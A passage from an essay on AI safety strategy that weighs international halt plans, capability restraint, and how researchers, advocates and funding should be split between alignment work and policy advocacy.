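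Plans can also change with political will. Plan A in *AI 2040* requires the American and Chinese governments to cooperate. The project's six authors, who include Kokotajlo and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, expect that superintelligence would otherwise arrive around 2030. If the deal breaks down, the computing power added since it began could be destroyed, for example through kill switches that each side's rival controls. *AI 2040* also sketches Plan S, a longer halt, which one author wrote might be better than Plan A. One author explained in an *AI 2040* discussion that the project's technical roadmap for alignment assumes Plan C, for a less cooperative world with much less lead time.

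This approach avoids relying on one estimate of *q*, and the roadmap prepares researchers for the less favourable case. Deciding how much to spend on each plan is still hard. Preparing for Plan A takes diplomats and people who can verify what chips are doing, while preparing for Plan C takes mostly engineers inside companies.

Carlsmith treats "capability restraint", his term for limiting AI development when safety requires it, as one of three safeguards. His earlier essay *Paths and waystations in AI safety* describes the other two as safety progress (the ability to develop more capable AI safely) and risk evaluation (the ability to judge how dangerous each step is). He supports a large effort on restraint but disagrees with advocates who want the AI safety community to all but abandon technical work. He also thinks domestic regulation is more realistic than a global agreement.

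He works at Anthropic, as he discloses, and so has reason to favour a position that allows his employer to keep building. But his reasoning doesn't depend on Anthropic's interests, and he argues for legal limits that would bind the company. He thinks a company taking a meaningful risk of killing everyone should have to satisfy a neutral third party before it proceeds, which is much more than American law now requires.

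Others want to move people from AI policy research to advocacy. A campaigner who had lobbied Congress for AI safety laws estimated in 2025 that about three people were researching American AI governance for every one trying to get a policy adopted. He thought the ratio should be reversed, because the main problem is that companies gain from releasing AI early while others bear much of the risk. He argued that more papers describing those incentives won't change them, and that waiting for better ideas or more experienced advocates would waste time the field may not have.

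He didn't want to take people from alignment research, which he expected companies to adopt readily. His argument is strongest for simple measures, such as independent audits, that lawmakers could pass using what they already know. It is weaker for a global limit, because nobody yet knows how to check compliance. He also defended regulation by comparing the cost of a strict law, around $1 billion a year for the industry, with the value of preventing a catastrophe. That comparison shows that such a law would be worth passing, but not how much one more lobbyist would improve its chances of passing.

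### People and money

Stephen McAleese, who tracks the size of the AI safety field, estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and about 500 on governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. If the campaigner's ratio of three to one held for all 500, about 125 of them would be advocates. Moving 60 technical researchers into advocacy would then cut the number of technical researchers by a tenth and increase the number of advocates by almost half.

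That comparison, which makes advocacy look neglected, assumes that people can easily switch from research to advocacy. A good machine-learning researcher may be a poor lobbyist, and many of the best researchers would rather work at an AI company than in politics. Funders can move money more easily than people. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy set aside about $40 million for technical safety research, and that July Britain's AI Security Institute announced a fund of about £15 million for alignment research. Governments evidently find it easier to pay for research than to accept limits on AI development, so private donors may do more good by supporting work that governments won't fund.

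Opponents of regulation can spend far more than its advocates. In August 2025 technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million, to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. A few million dollars for advocates may therefore achieve less than the small size of their field suggests. But employees and chief executives now endorse some of what the advocates want, which gives the advocates allies they lacked in 2023.

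Companies may not keep their promises to fund research either. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the alignment of superintelligence. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised share. Advocates can increase the amount of alignment research by pressing companies to keep such promises.

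For someone who puts *F* at 10% or more, the numbers support assigning most technical people to alignment research, especially to methods that developers can use soon. They also support spending more on three neglected jobs: working out how to verify an agreement, getting military programmes to adopt safety methods, and writing laws that stop a few people from controlling obedient AI. These jobs would be useful under several estimates of *q* and don't require campaigners to win a worldwide halt. A person who puts *F* near zero should devote a much larger share of resources to restraint, as MIRI does. A serious AI accident could justify moving more people into advocacy, because officials might then be much easier to persuade, but a campaign would need to recruit and train many of those people beforehand.
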